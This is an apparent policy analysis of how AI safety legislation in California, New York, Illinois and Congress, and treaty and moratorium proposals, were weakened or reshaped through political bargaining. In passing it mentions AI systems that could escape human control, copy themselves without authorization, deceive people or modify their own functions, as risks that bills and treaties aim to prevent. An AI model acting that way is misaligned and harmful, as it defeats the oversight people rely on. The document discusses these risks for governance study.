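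Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic supported SB 3261 that spring, while OpenAI supported a rival bill, SB 3444. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, if they published a safety protocol and a transparency report. Experts told Fortune that the bill was unlikely to pass. The text that became law omits both SB 3444's liability shield and SB 3261's liability for harm to children.

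Edly-Allen filed the real text of SB 315 as an amendment on May 11, 2026. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), three more amendments followed, the Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 on May 21, and the House passed it unchanged 110 to 0 on May 27.

The main dispute was over audits. Schweikert (2026) reports in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances as Advocates Say It's Only the First Step* that the Senate's Republican leader, John Curran, complained in committee that nothing in the text would stop a next-door neighbor from serving as an auditor. Edly-Allen answered with stricter rules. The final text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires auditors to have experience with frontier model safety or employ people who do. Neither the auditor nor the audited company may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend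 on the result. The changes strengthened the provision and won over Curran, who later signed on as a co-sponsor.

Other changes weakened the Illinois bill. A package of amendments, based on requests from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, the state's emergency agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation, also delayed the main duties from 2027 to 2028. The amendments made clear that private citizens could not sue under the law. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on July 6. It takes effect in January 2027, but companies don't need a published framework or an audit until January 2028.

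The audit is fairly modest, because auditors check whether a company has followed the law and its own safety framework, not whether the framework is any good. Secure AI's policy director, Scott Wisor, says in *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) that a company could promise four steps, take all four, and still have a model that is too risky to release. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights points out that a vague framework would also be hard to audit, because nobody can check a promise that a company "may" consult outside experts.

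The audit still adds a way to detect violations of a framework law. A company that ignores its own published framework can be fined in all three states, but in California and New York the attorney general would first have to find out about the violation. In Illinois an independent auditor will check for compliance every year, and the company must publish a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

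### The versions side by side

The table follows the dilution checklist, leaving out how each law ends.

| Version | Main duties apply to | Ban on dangerous releases | Independent audits | Usual time to report an incident | Maximum fines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Models above 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing | Yes | From 2028 | 72 hours | 10% of development cost, then 30% | Vetoed in a later version |
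| SB 1047, final | As above | Yes | Yes | 72 hours | Similar percentages, but only after harm or an imminent threat | Vetoed |
| SB 53, law | Developers of models above 10^26 operations with more than $500 million in revenue | No | No, only disclosure | 15 days | $1 million | January 2026 |
| RAISE, before the governor's changes | Developers of frontier models that spent over $100 million on training computation | Yes | In an early version | 72 hours | $10 million, then $30 million | Before 2027 |
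| RAISE, as amended | As in SB 53 | No | No, only disclosure | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315, law | As in SB 53 | No | Every year from 2028 | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027; main duties 2028 |

The three states' laws now resemble each other closely. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a common model for state regulation, with matching definitions and thresholds. None of the current laws includes the release ban that was in SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act. New York and Illinois ended up with reporting times closer to SB 1047's than to SB 53's.

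### Why the audits survived in Illinois

Proposals to require audits had failed in both California and New York. The clearest difference in Illinois was that OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill. This split the industry, because TechNet, NetChoice, the Chamber of Progress and other trade groups opposed it. Legislators who wanted audits could point out that two of the companies to be audited supported the bill. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* also attributes the result to a sudden change of heart by a key voice in the debate. This may well be OpenAI, which had earlier supported the liability shield.

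OpenAI's head of global affairs has publicly explained the company's reasons in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). The essay argues that states can create a national standard in practice by passing laws that share certain elements, including independent audits. It also warns against "policy creep" beyond those elements, so OpenAI may have accepted audits partly to discourage other states from adding something it liked less. Illinois legislators also had an interest in a shared standard. They estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the US AI market.

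Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and smaller AI companies, used uniformity to argue against the audits, telling the committee that they broke with the principle of three states following the same framework. He also called them an expensive requirement for companies with few or no lawyers. The requirement applies only to large frontier developers, which have more than $500 million in revenue, but Kudon replied that this would soon be an ordinary sum for an AI company.

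TechNet had a better objection, that no established standards or certificates exist for auditing AI safety. Didech told CBS News, in *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill*, that legislators had looked into this and found that specialist firms and large accounting companies could do the work. The delay to 2028 gives these auditors time to prepare.

The status quo had also changed by May 2026, because the largest developers already had to follow California's SB 53 and were preparing for New York's law. Copying those laws in Illinois would have demanded little more of developers and achieved little beyond letting a third attorney general enforce the same rules, so a legislature that wanted its law to matter had to go further. Later bills had moved toward SB 53 once it passed, an effect CSIS calls "lock-in". This weakened New York's bill but gave Illinois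 a minimum to build on.

Recent events may also have made legislators or the governor want stricter rules. Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model a month before, and at the signing Didech referred to Mythos and to an AI-assisted attack on a water utility. The testimony is not enough to separate the effect of these events from that of the companies' support, because both came in the same few weeks.

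Illinois Governor JB Pritzker did not demand a rewrite. He blamed Congress and the President for failing to pass similar legislation and said that many of them were captive to special interests. People who wanted a bill had done the bargaining before the final votes, and the text that reached Pritzker had passed the House with no votes against it. Its narrow scope made it easier to sign. The law firm Akerman argues that the bill was designed to avoid constitutional and political trouble by relying on disclosure and private auditors.

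### Lobbying and campaign money

The best-documented spending concerns New York. Lapowsky reports that the American Innovators Network, backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, spent more than $300,000 to oppose AI regulation there in 2025. Leading the Future, a political fund financed by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, ran an advertisement against Bores, a congressional candidate. It appeared in December, many months before the primary and just as Hochul was deciding on the RAISE Act. One person who had read Hochul's proposal guessed that the fund had frightened her.

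That is a guess, and Bores, on the other side, had recently held a fundraiser that raised $250,000 for Hochul's campaign. Hochul's spokesperson said donations do not affect government decisions and that the governor judges bills on their merits. The timing of the advertisement suggests the fund may have hoped to influence her, but it does not show that the fund succeeded. Hochul could also have chosen California's text to spare companies a second set of rules, or because it would be easier to defend against federal attempts to preempt it.

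Illinois offers a rough comparison with New York. The American Innovators Network opposed stricter rules in both states. It got much of what it wanted in New York, but Illinois passed its audit requirement over the group's objections, so the group's opposition did not decide the result. The governors and the largest developers took different positions in the two states. The difference in the developers' positions may be more troubling for anyone who wants binding limits, because if audits pass once OpenAI and Anthropic accept them, a rule that both companies reject may have much poorer prospects.

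### How far the pattern reaches

The texts support CSIS's finding that moderate bills passed where stricter ones failed, but the sample is small. Of the six state bills CSIS examined, three had become law by the summer of 2026, two were still pending and only SB 1047 had failed outright. The other evidence is individual provisions dropped during negotiations, such as RAISE's release ban. CSIS says industry opposition and worries that the rules were too prescriptive likely caused these losses.

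The three states are not independent tests of how bargaining affects AI safety laws. Key lawmakers coordinated their bills, and many of the same companies and campaign groups took part in each debate. New York's final text is largely a copy of California's. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three states, so the cases are weak evidence of how a divided or Republican government would bargain over the same rules.

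It is also hard to tell what the sponsors could have won. Newsom might have vetoed any bill with a release ban, or might have signed one that defined covered models differently. Hochul might have accepted RAISE's original scope if legislators had been willing to risk a veto. A law with more duties also doesn't necessarily make AI safer. Because Newsom vetoed SB 1047, nobody can know whether its requirements would have prevented an accident or mainly produced paperwork.

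Illinois is an exception to the pattern of weakening, but its law has not yet been put into practice. The legislature can still amend it, as New York's did before enforcement began, and Congress could override all three states' laws before the first auditor files a report.

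## What has bargaining in the US Congress produced?

In May 2025, House Republicans added a clause to President Trump's tax and spending bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most laws regulating AI for ten years. This was an unusually broad form of preemption, the overriding of state laws by federal law, because no federal rules would have replaced the state ones. House members had to vote on the bill as a whole, and they passed it by one vote. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, who voted for it, said afterwards that she hadn't known about the clause and would have voted no if she had.

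The Senate took up the bill under the special budget procedure, which limits what a bill can contain, so supporters turned the ban into a condition on federal broadband money. In late June, Senators Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn agreed to shorten the ban from ten years to five and to exempt some state laws, including those protecting children online. Blackburn abandoned the compromise a day later. In July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the clause, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

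That margin overstates the opposition. Cruz himself voted for removal once the compromise had collapsed, and other supporters gained nothing by staying on the losing side.

The episode shows that bargaining can also weaken proposals to deregulate AI. The sponsors lacked votes and tried to win them by offering a shorter term and exemptions, much as Wiener narrowed SB 1047 in California. Both efforts failed. The failure of SB 1047 meant no new limits on developers, while the failure in Congress left states free to impose them.

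Republicans tried again in November 2025. LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), a commentary from a legal research institute, describes a last-minute attempt to insert preemption into the annual defense authorization bill, which Congress almost always passes. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that this failed too. In December, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to withhold some of the funding in a $42.5 billion broadband program from states whose AI laws it considered onerous. By June 2026, legal challenges had stalled the administration's effort, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so companies that wanted lasting relief still needed Congress to act.

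### Preemption as a bargaining chip

Large AI companies have two reasons to want preemption of state laws. It would spare them from following several sets of rules, and it would stop any single state from adding a much stricter one. Many supporters of AI safety rules want federal duties on developers, which Congress has never passed. A bill that combines preemption with federal duties can attract votes that neither would get alone.

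Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, LawAI reports. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. On June 4, 2026, they published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the bipartisan draft would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but states could still have regulated how people use AI. In return, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire licensed auditors every six months. Fines could have reached $1 million a day for each violation.

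The audits and the preemption would both have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Each side would have had a reason to negotiate a renewal, because without one companies would have lost their protection from state laws and safety advocates would have lost the federal audits. If only the audits had been set to expire, companies could have waited for them to end.

Trade groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the draft, but many Democrats and campaign groups did not. The co-chairs of House Democrats' AI commission said it "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO labor federation, opposed any preemption of states' authority over AI development (MeriTalk, *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*). Brad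 Carson, who leads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft would turn a floor for state laws into a federal ceiling.

Carson's objection is mainly about laws that states haven't passed yet. The draft was stricter than existing state laws in some ways, since Illinois requires an audit only once a year and California and New York require none. But within nine months, New York had gone further than California, and Illinois further than New York. Preemption would have stopped the next state from going further.

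Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom said in May that preemption gets harder the longer Congress waits (Broadband Breakfast, *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands*, 2026). Each new state law is another that members of Congress would have to vote to displace. But it also gives companies another set of rules to follow, so they may accept stricter federal duties in exchange for preemption.

### The FRONTIER Act

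As a single bill, the draft could have gone to as many as eight House committees. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reports that its drafters split it into 11 bills by subject, and that in July the Science Committee cleared the bills assigned to it. The rules for the most powerful models became the FRONTIER Act, which LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) records as introduced on July 23 and sent mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. By mid-September none of the bills had reached the House floor.

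Splitting a bill prevents one hostile committee chair from stopping all of it. It also makes trades harder, because a member who would have accepted preemption to get money for worker training can now vote for the training alone. Obernolte hoped to recombine the pieces for a floor vote in December, which would have made those trades possible again after the committees had finished.

The FRONTIER Act has three levels of duties, set out in the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026):

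- Any developer of a model trained with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious incidents.
- A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over three years must also publish a safety framework, follow it and pay for an annual compliance audit.
- A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending must also hire a licensed "independent verification organization" to judge whether its framework is good enough.

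The spending tests would cover well-funded start-ups that the state laws' revenue test can miss. The third level also goes beyond Illinois's audit, which checks only whether a company follows the law and its own framework. But its standard is loose. A model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, so a company that predicts enormous benefits could justify a large risk.

The bill also contains a binding limit. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, and each renewal would require a new finding by the Secretary. Violations could cost $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes. None of the three state laws gives officials this power. But the bill would also limit the government, because these orders would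 be the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds.

Some provisions of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) could weaken the law after it passes. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending but not lower them, so if developers learned to build equally dangerous models with less computation, the department could not extend the law to cover them. The verification duty would start no sooner than a year after the department licensed the first organization to do this work, so an administration that disliked the duty could delay it by issuing no licenses.

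Preemption became narrower between June and July. The June draft covered state laws on AI development in general, while the July bill covers only state rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting. The July bill would probably spare California's law requiring companies to summarize their training data, which Trahan's office said the June draft would displace. But the sponsors' summary mentions no expiry date for the July version, which could make it stronger in the long run than the three-year freeze.

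In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, credited the public discussion with producing a better bill. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called the bill the most promising proposal so far for governing frontier AI, partly because outside experts could update their methods without a new law. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, Americans for Responsible Innovation still opposed the preemption and complained that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. The bill would let any member of the public report a serious safety incident in confidence, but that would not cover a company that ignores its own framework for months without causing an incident.

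As the table shows, the preemption proposals narrowed over 18 months, and from 2026 their sponsors also offered federal duties in return.

| Proposal | State laws it would displace | Duration | Federal duties on developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House clause, May 2025 | Most AI laws | 10 years | None | Senators rewrote it |
| Senate compromise, June 2025 | AI laws, with exceptions | 5 years | None | Senate removed the clause, 99 to 1 |
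| Great American AI Act, June 2026 draft | Laws on AI development | 3 years | Safety frameworks and audits every six months | Authors split it into 11 bills |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Rules on catastrophic-risk transparency, audits and incident reports | No expiry in the sponsors' summary | Frameworks, audits, outside assessments and emergency orders | Sent to committee |
| Reported rewrite, November 2026 | Only those less strict than the federal rules | Not reported | More incident reporting, and audits of AI that helps build AI | Trahan still working on it |

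### What the elections changed

Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and Trahan began rewriting the FRONTIER Act. According to Politico reporting summarized in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the new version would preempt only state laws less strict than the federal law. It would also expand incident reporting and require companies to disclose recursive self-improvement (using AI to develop its own successors, largely without people) and let auditors examine it. Obernolte had not signed on by December 1, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

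The change fits the bargaining models. In June, Trahan could make a deal with Republicans or expect no bill from a Congress they controlled. After the election, waiting became more attractive, because from January Democratic leaders will decide which bills reach the floor. Democrats also won six more governorships, which makes further state laws more likely if Congress does nothing.

The rewrite would remove most of what companies were getting from the trade. It would set a national minimum, but any state could still pass a stricter rule. Safety advocates would get that minimum and give up almost nothing. The rewrite may therefore lose the Republicans it needs, and the industry groups that supported the June draft have less reason to lobby for it.

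The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January. Trahan and Obernolte could reintroduce it together in the next Congress, but they would have to bargain with different committee chairs and a different majority.

Members of Congress have come closer to agreement on computer chips. Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers from both parties want the year-end defense bill to restrict chip exports to China, and that the Republican Speaker and the House Democratic leader both support doing so. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips. These rules would limit what Chinese developers can buy but not what American companies build or release. The burden would fall mainly on foreign companies and chip sellers. A scandal over Nvidia's chief executive had also just weakened the best-known opponent of export controls.

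### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The FRONTIER Act lets companies keep building more powerful models unless the government finds an imminent danger. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would instead permanently prohibit one category of AI and pause work on other advanced systems until federal rules exist.

News reports disagree on when the sponsors introduced the bill to ban artificial superintelligence. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) gives September 3, but the press release Sen. Bernie Sanders' office issued that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, calls the legislation "forthcoming". The sponsors unveiled the bill on September 23, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026)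 noted that it still had no number. September 23 is therefore a better date for the bill than September 3, when the sponsors only announced it.

The definition of superintelligence narrowed in those three weeks. The early summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to do so. The later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covered a system that exceeds human abilities across most domains. Both also covered a system capable of disempowering humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

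The earlier wording might have banned models already on sale, which match people at many tasks. The later version partly avoids this problem, but it makes it easier for companies to argue that a model is not quite superhuman in most domains. Because these are summaries and not successive bill texts, they are only weak evidence that the bill was weakened. They do suggest that sponsors of even a very strict bill began adjusting it before their opponents could demand changes.

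Casar told reporters that besides systems meeting that definition, the bill would ban those with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", including the ability to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive people or modify their own functions. Depending on how regulators read these terms, the ban could still cover some current models.

A new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, advised by a board of scientists, would write the rules and enforce the ban. Companies would have to submit plans before developing an advanced system and get the department's approval before releasing it. The department would monitor systems for dangerous abilities, supervise the removal of those abilities and oversee the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the rules could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate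 death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution.

The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, supported by export controls and cooperation among allies. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the tech industry, object to a mandatory American pause without such an agreement, but the bill's domestic pause would not depend on one.

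The pause would change what happens when negotiators disagree. Under most AI bills, companies can carry on until regulators finish writing the rules, so delay usually helps them. During the pause they would have to stop, and delay would cost them money every day. As in Oregon's school votes, a worse fallback would make people accept more than they otherwise would, so companies might agree to strict rules to resume work. A president who opposed the law could weaken this effect by quickly appointing officials who wrote lenient rules.

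Sanders had already tried a similar approach. In March 2026 he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would halt construction of new data centers until Congress passed a law protecting the public from AI. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chaired. A harsh fallback gives its supporters leverage only after it becomes law, and opponents who foresee that leverage have a strong reason to stop the bill before it passes.

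### Could a moratorium bill pass unchanged?

Congress has not yet voted on a ban on artificial superintelligence. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which had struggled to agree on milder rules. Some employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI. But the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for safeguards and wants an enforceable deal with China, preferred what its chief executive called "a more measured approach".

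The Democratic caucus has 56 of the 100 Senate seats, so even if it were united, it would need four Republican votes to end debate on the bill and 11 to override a veto. In the House, which has at least 259 Democrats, sponsors could lose up to 41 of them and still have the 218 votes needed for a majority.

Each Democrat who votes no raises the number of Republicans needed by one. If ten Democratic senators opposed the ban, its supporters would need 14 Republicans to end debate and 21, almost half of the Republican caucus, to override a veto. That many Democrats could plausibly oppose it, because the bill's two sponsors come from the Democratic Party's progressive wing and many of their colleagues favor the disclosure and audit rules that companies already accept.

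The veto may be the larger obstacle. At the United Nations in September, Trump attacked what he called a "globalist scheme to control" AI and said that whoever wins the race for superintelligence wins overall. While he holds that view, the most important threshold is the 67 Senate votes needed to override a veto, rather than the 60 needed to end a filibuster. A bill he was willing to sign would need only four Republican senators, so sponsors have a strong incentive to cut whatever the White House dislikes.

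Public opinion could change this. Hendrix cites an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. But people who want stricter rules may still oppose a ban, and senators from safe seats may see little risk in ignoring both polls.

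If parts of the Sanders-Casar bill become law, it will most likely be through a milder bill. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders already allow temporary bans on particular models, and Trahan's rewrite would add rules on AI that helps build AI, one of the dangers Casar named. A later bill that required approval before release but dropped the pause and the prison terms would be much weaker than the Sanders-Casar bill but still much stricter than current federal law.

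### The White House Accord

The Trump administration has preferred voluntary arrangements. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions one of them, the June order on early access to frontier models. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Its signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

The White House later added deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. The companies must hire auditors a month before the standards are due, which makes it harder to know what the auditors will check.

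The Accord is much faster than legislation. Its auditors should be in place about a year before Illinois requires its first audit, and it didn't need a Senate vote. It also covers companies in every state without displacing any state law. But a company that misses a deadline breaks no law and owes no fine, and a future administration could drop the Accord without asking Congress.

A voluntary agreement may also make a statute harder to pass. A senator who would have voted for mandatory audits when the alternative was no federal audits may decide that voluntary ones are good enough. President Bush's counteroffer on the minimum wage may have had a similar effect in 1989. If a signatory publicly broke its promises, the effect could reverse, because the senator would have evidence that voluntary audits don't work.

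## Why do some people expect a treaty or a moratorium to escape dilution?

The release bans in SB 1047 and New York's RAISE Act never became law, and Congress has not passed a binding limit on AI development. Some people who want such a limit have turned to agreements between governments. Their strictest proposals go much further than any AI law now in force, but no government has adopted them, so they haven't yet been through the kind of bargaining that weakened the bills.

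### A treaty against superintelligence

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose researchers think superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the full text of a treaty. Under it, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress toward superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers can build it safely. Scher and colleagues present the treaty as an end goal and acknowledge that governments don't yet have the political will to adopt it.

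The draft limits the computation that developers may use in training:

- Above 10^24 operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, developers must submit their code and data in advance and use only approved techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree before training starts.
- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.

A lower limit of 10^23 covers further training of existing models. Companies have published many of these models, so governments can't stop people from running them, but governments could prevent large upgrades.

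MIRI's ban would start at a hundredth of the compute threshold in California's SB 53. It would have outlawed training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that used about 3 × 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues counted between 50 and 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025.

To prevent secret training, countries would have 120 days to put every large cluster of AI chips into registered facilities. "Large" means more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Owners could keep their chips and still run existing models. Inspectors would check how the chips were used with cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work. Owners would have to switch off any chips that inspectors couldn't verify. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about a week to reach 10^22 operations but two years to reach 10^24, so a banned training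 run on an unregistered cluster would be impractical.

Better training methods would gradually undermine these limits. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third every year. At that rate, a model that takes 9 × 10^24 operations to train today could be matched with 10^24 in two years. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training across scattered chips and on better AI chips. It allows research on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Governments would interview researchers and keep track of where they work. Scher and colleagues consider this feasible because the leading companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

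A country that suspects cheating could request a short-notice inspection. The treaty's Executive Council would have to approve it by consensus, and the Council would start with two members, the United States and China. Either could therefore block an inspection of its own sites, although each would use its intelligence agencies to watch the other. Penalties would begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, members could sabotage or bomb facilities that were developing superintelligence, even in countries that had never signed the treaty.

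Scher and colleagues expect governments to adopt all this gradually. In MIRI's *Summary*, the United States and China first begin to track their own chips and promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They then disclose their most powerful systems to each other and give notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after these steps. The early steps are promises and disclosures, like much of what the White House Accord and the state laws already contain, and governments could stop there.

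### A halt that depends on test results

The Existential Risk Observatory, another nonprofit, proposed a Conditional AI Safety Treaty in a late 2024 essay in TIME. The treaty's members, including at least the United States and China, would let development continue until AI came too close to escaping human control, then halt potentially unsafe training within their borders. Government AI safety institutes would decide when that point had come. A developer could still build a more general model by showing that the risk of losing control of it was below, for example, 0.002 percent a year, which the essay gives as the accepted level for nuclear reactors.

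Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) developed the idea further in *International Agreements on AI Safety*. The institutes would set a compute threshold and periodically examine models above it during development, with access to their inner workings. If the institutes found an unacceptable risk, governments would have to make the developer pause. This trigger is broader than the one in the essay because it includes malicious use and other malfunctions as well as loss of control.

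Governments might find such a treaty easier to sign because it would not stop any work immediately. But they would face the hardest decision later, when a company might already have spent billions on the model. The tests are also immature. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI Security Institute as saying that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe, so it is hard to see how a developer could prove a risk as low as 0.002 percent. Security rules may also prevent institutes from fully testing foreign models, in which case each country would mostly judge its own companies. A government that disliked the halt could appoint more lenient people to its institute without amending the treaty.

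### The call for red lines

In September 2025, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*. More than 300 prominent people have signed it, including Nobel laureates, former heads of state and senior staff at OpenAI and Anthropic. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53, has also signed, so people can support a treaty without giving up on legislation. The signatories urge governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines (absolute prohibitions on certain uses or behaviors of AI) with "robust enforcement mechanisms".

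The call doesn't endorse any particular red line. The organizers give examples, such as bans on letting AI control nuclear launches and on systems that can copy themselves without human authorization, but they leave the choice and the wording to scientists and diplomats. They describe red lines as the "lowest common denominator" states can agree on. The steps they suggested for the end of 2026 are also milder than their headline demand. They hoped for a UN resolution inviting negotiations, or a joint statement from a group of ministers launching them, and neither would have banned anything.

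Governments had not agreed on red lines by early December. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported on November 24 that Secretary-General António Guterres wanted countries to develop a global framework for AI risks within a year, a timeline that would run well past the campaign's deadline.

### Does a simple ban leave less to trade away?

A supporter of a ban could argue that it gives opponents less to bargain over, though none of the proposals above makes this argument directly. SB 1047 contained a new state agency, a legal standard of care and several kinds of penalty, and Wiener could give up or soften each one to win support. The sponsor of a flat ban has no such parts to offer. Exceptions to a ban would also be easier for the public to notice, because a rule like "nobody may train a model above this size" is easier to remember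 than the details of an audit.

Even a flat ban requires many detailed decisions, as the MIRI draft shows. It has 15 articles and leaves several important definitions to unwritten annexes. Scher and colleagues admit that their definition of AI may be too broad and might need changes to exclude ordinary software such as spellcheckers. The treaty's technical body could exempt medical technology, self-driving cars and safety tests, even above 10^24 operations. Military and intelligence data centers could get less intrusive monitoring, which Scher and colleagues say would make the agreement more palatable. Companies and defense ministries would have good reason to seek wider exceptions.

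The limit itself is also open to bargaining. Scholefield and colleagues compared proposals by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, by Tolga Bilge, by Robert Trager and colleagues, and by the campaign group PauseAI. All the proposals aim to reduce the risks of advanced AI through an international agreement, but their lowest thresholds differ by a factor of 10,000.

| Proposal or law | Threshold, in operations | What happens above it |
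|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil | 10^21 | Treaty restrictions begin |
| Scher and colleagues | 10^22 | Inspectors must approve training |
| | 10^24 | Ban |
| Bilge | 10^23 | Only a joint international laboratory may develop models |
| | 2.5 × 10^25 | Ban |
| Trager and colleagues | 10^24 | International standards apply |
| PauseAI | 10^25 | Treaty restrictions begin; other tests also apply |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Companies must evaluate models and reduce risks |
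| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Large developers must publish safety frameworks |

Raising the threshold in MIRI's proposed ban from 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP would change a single digit but permit almost every model that existed in May 2026, by Epoch AI's count. A simple ban can therefore lose most of its strength in one edit, though that edit would be easy to spot. By contrast, few people outside the debate would have noticed how the August 2024 amendments to SB 1047 narrowed its penalties.

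### Would it help if rivals had to stop too?

A domestic law can't stop foreign competitors, so its opponents can always argue that it will let those competitors overtake. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, developers in other countries would probably catch up in a couple of years. They conclude that a halt has to cover every country. Scholefield and colleagues warn that competition between states could lead them to neglect safety. If a treaty bound all the rivals, each government could accept a strict rule without giving another country the lead, and legislators would have less reason to weaken it.

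This argument, unlike the one about simple bans, comes from the treaty proposals themselves, and it addresses a real obstacle. Trump's remarks at the United Nations about the race for superintelligence suggest that fear of losing matters to the White House. A credible promise that China would stop too might ease that fear, but it would depend on verification, which the two governments would also have to negotiate.

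But many objections to AI laws have nothing to do with foreign rivals. Companies and trade groups complained about compliance costs, missing audit standards and differences between states. A halt would cost a developer the revenue from its next model even if every competitor stopped too. The leading country would also give up more than the others, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of the American lead among the drawbacks of their plan. American negotiators could reasonably want something in return, perhaps a higher threshold or more exceptions.

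### Do heads of government bargain differently?

Scher and colleagues expect leaders to act once they understand the danger, arguing that even a 10 percent chance of human extinction should persuade them. A supporter could add that these leaders are responsible for national survival, while legislators hear mainly from companies. This contrast is another reconstruction, but Olson's point that a few companies organize more easily than the public gives it some support. A president deciding on a treaty would also get advice from generals, diplomats and intelligence officials, most of whom don't depend on AI companies for their careers.

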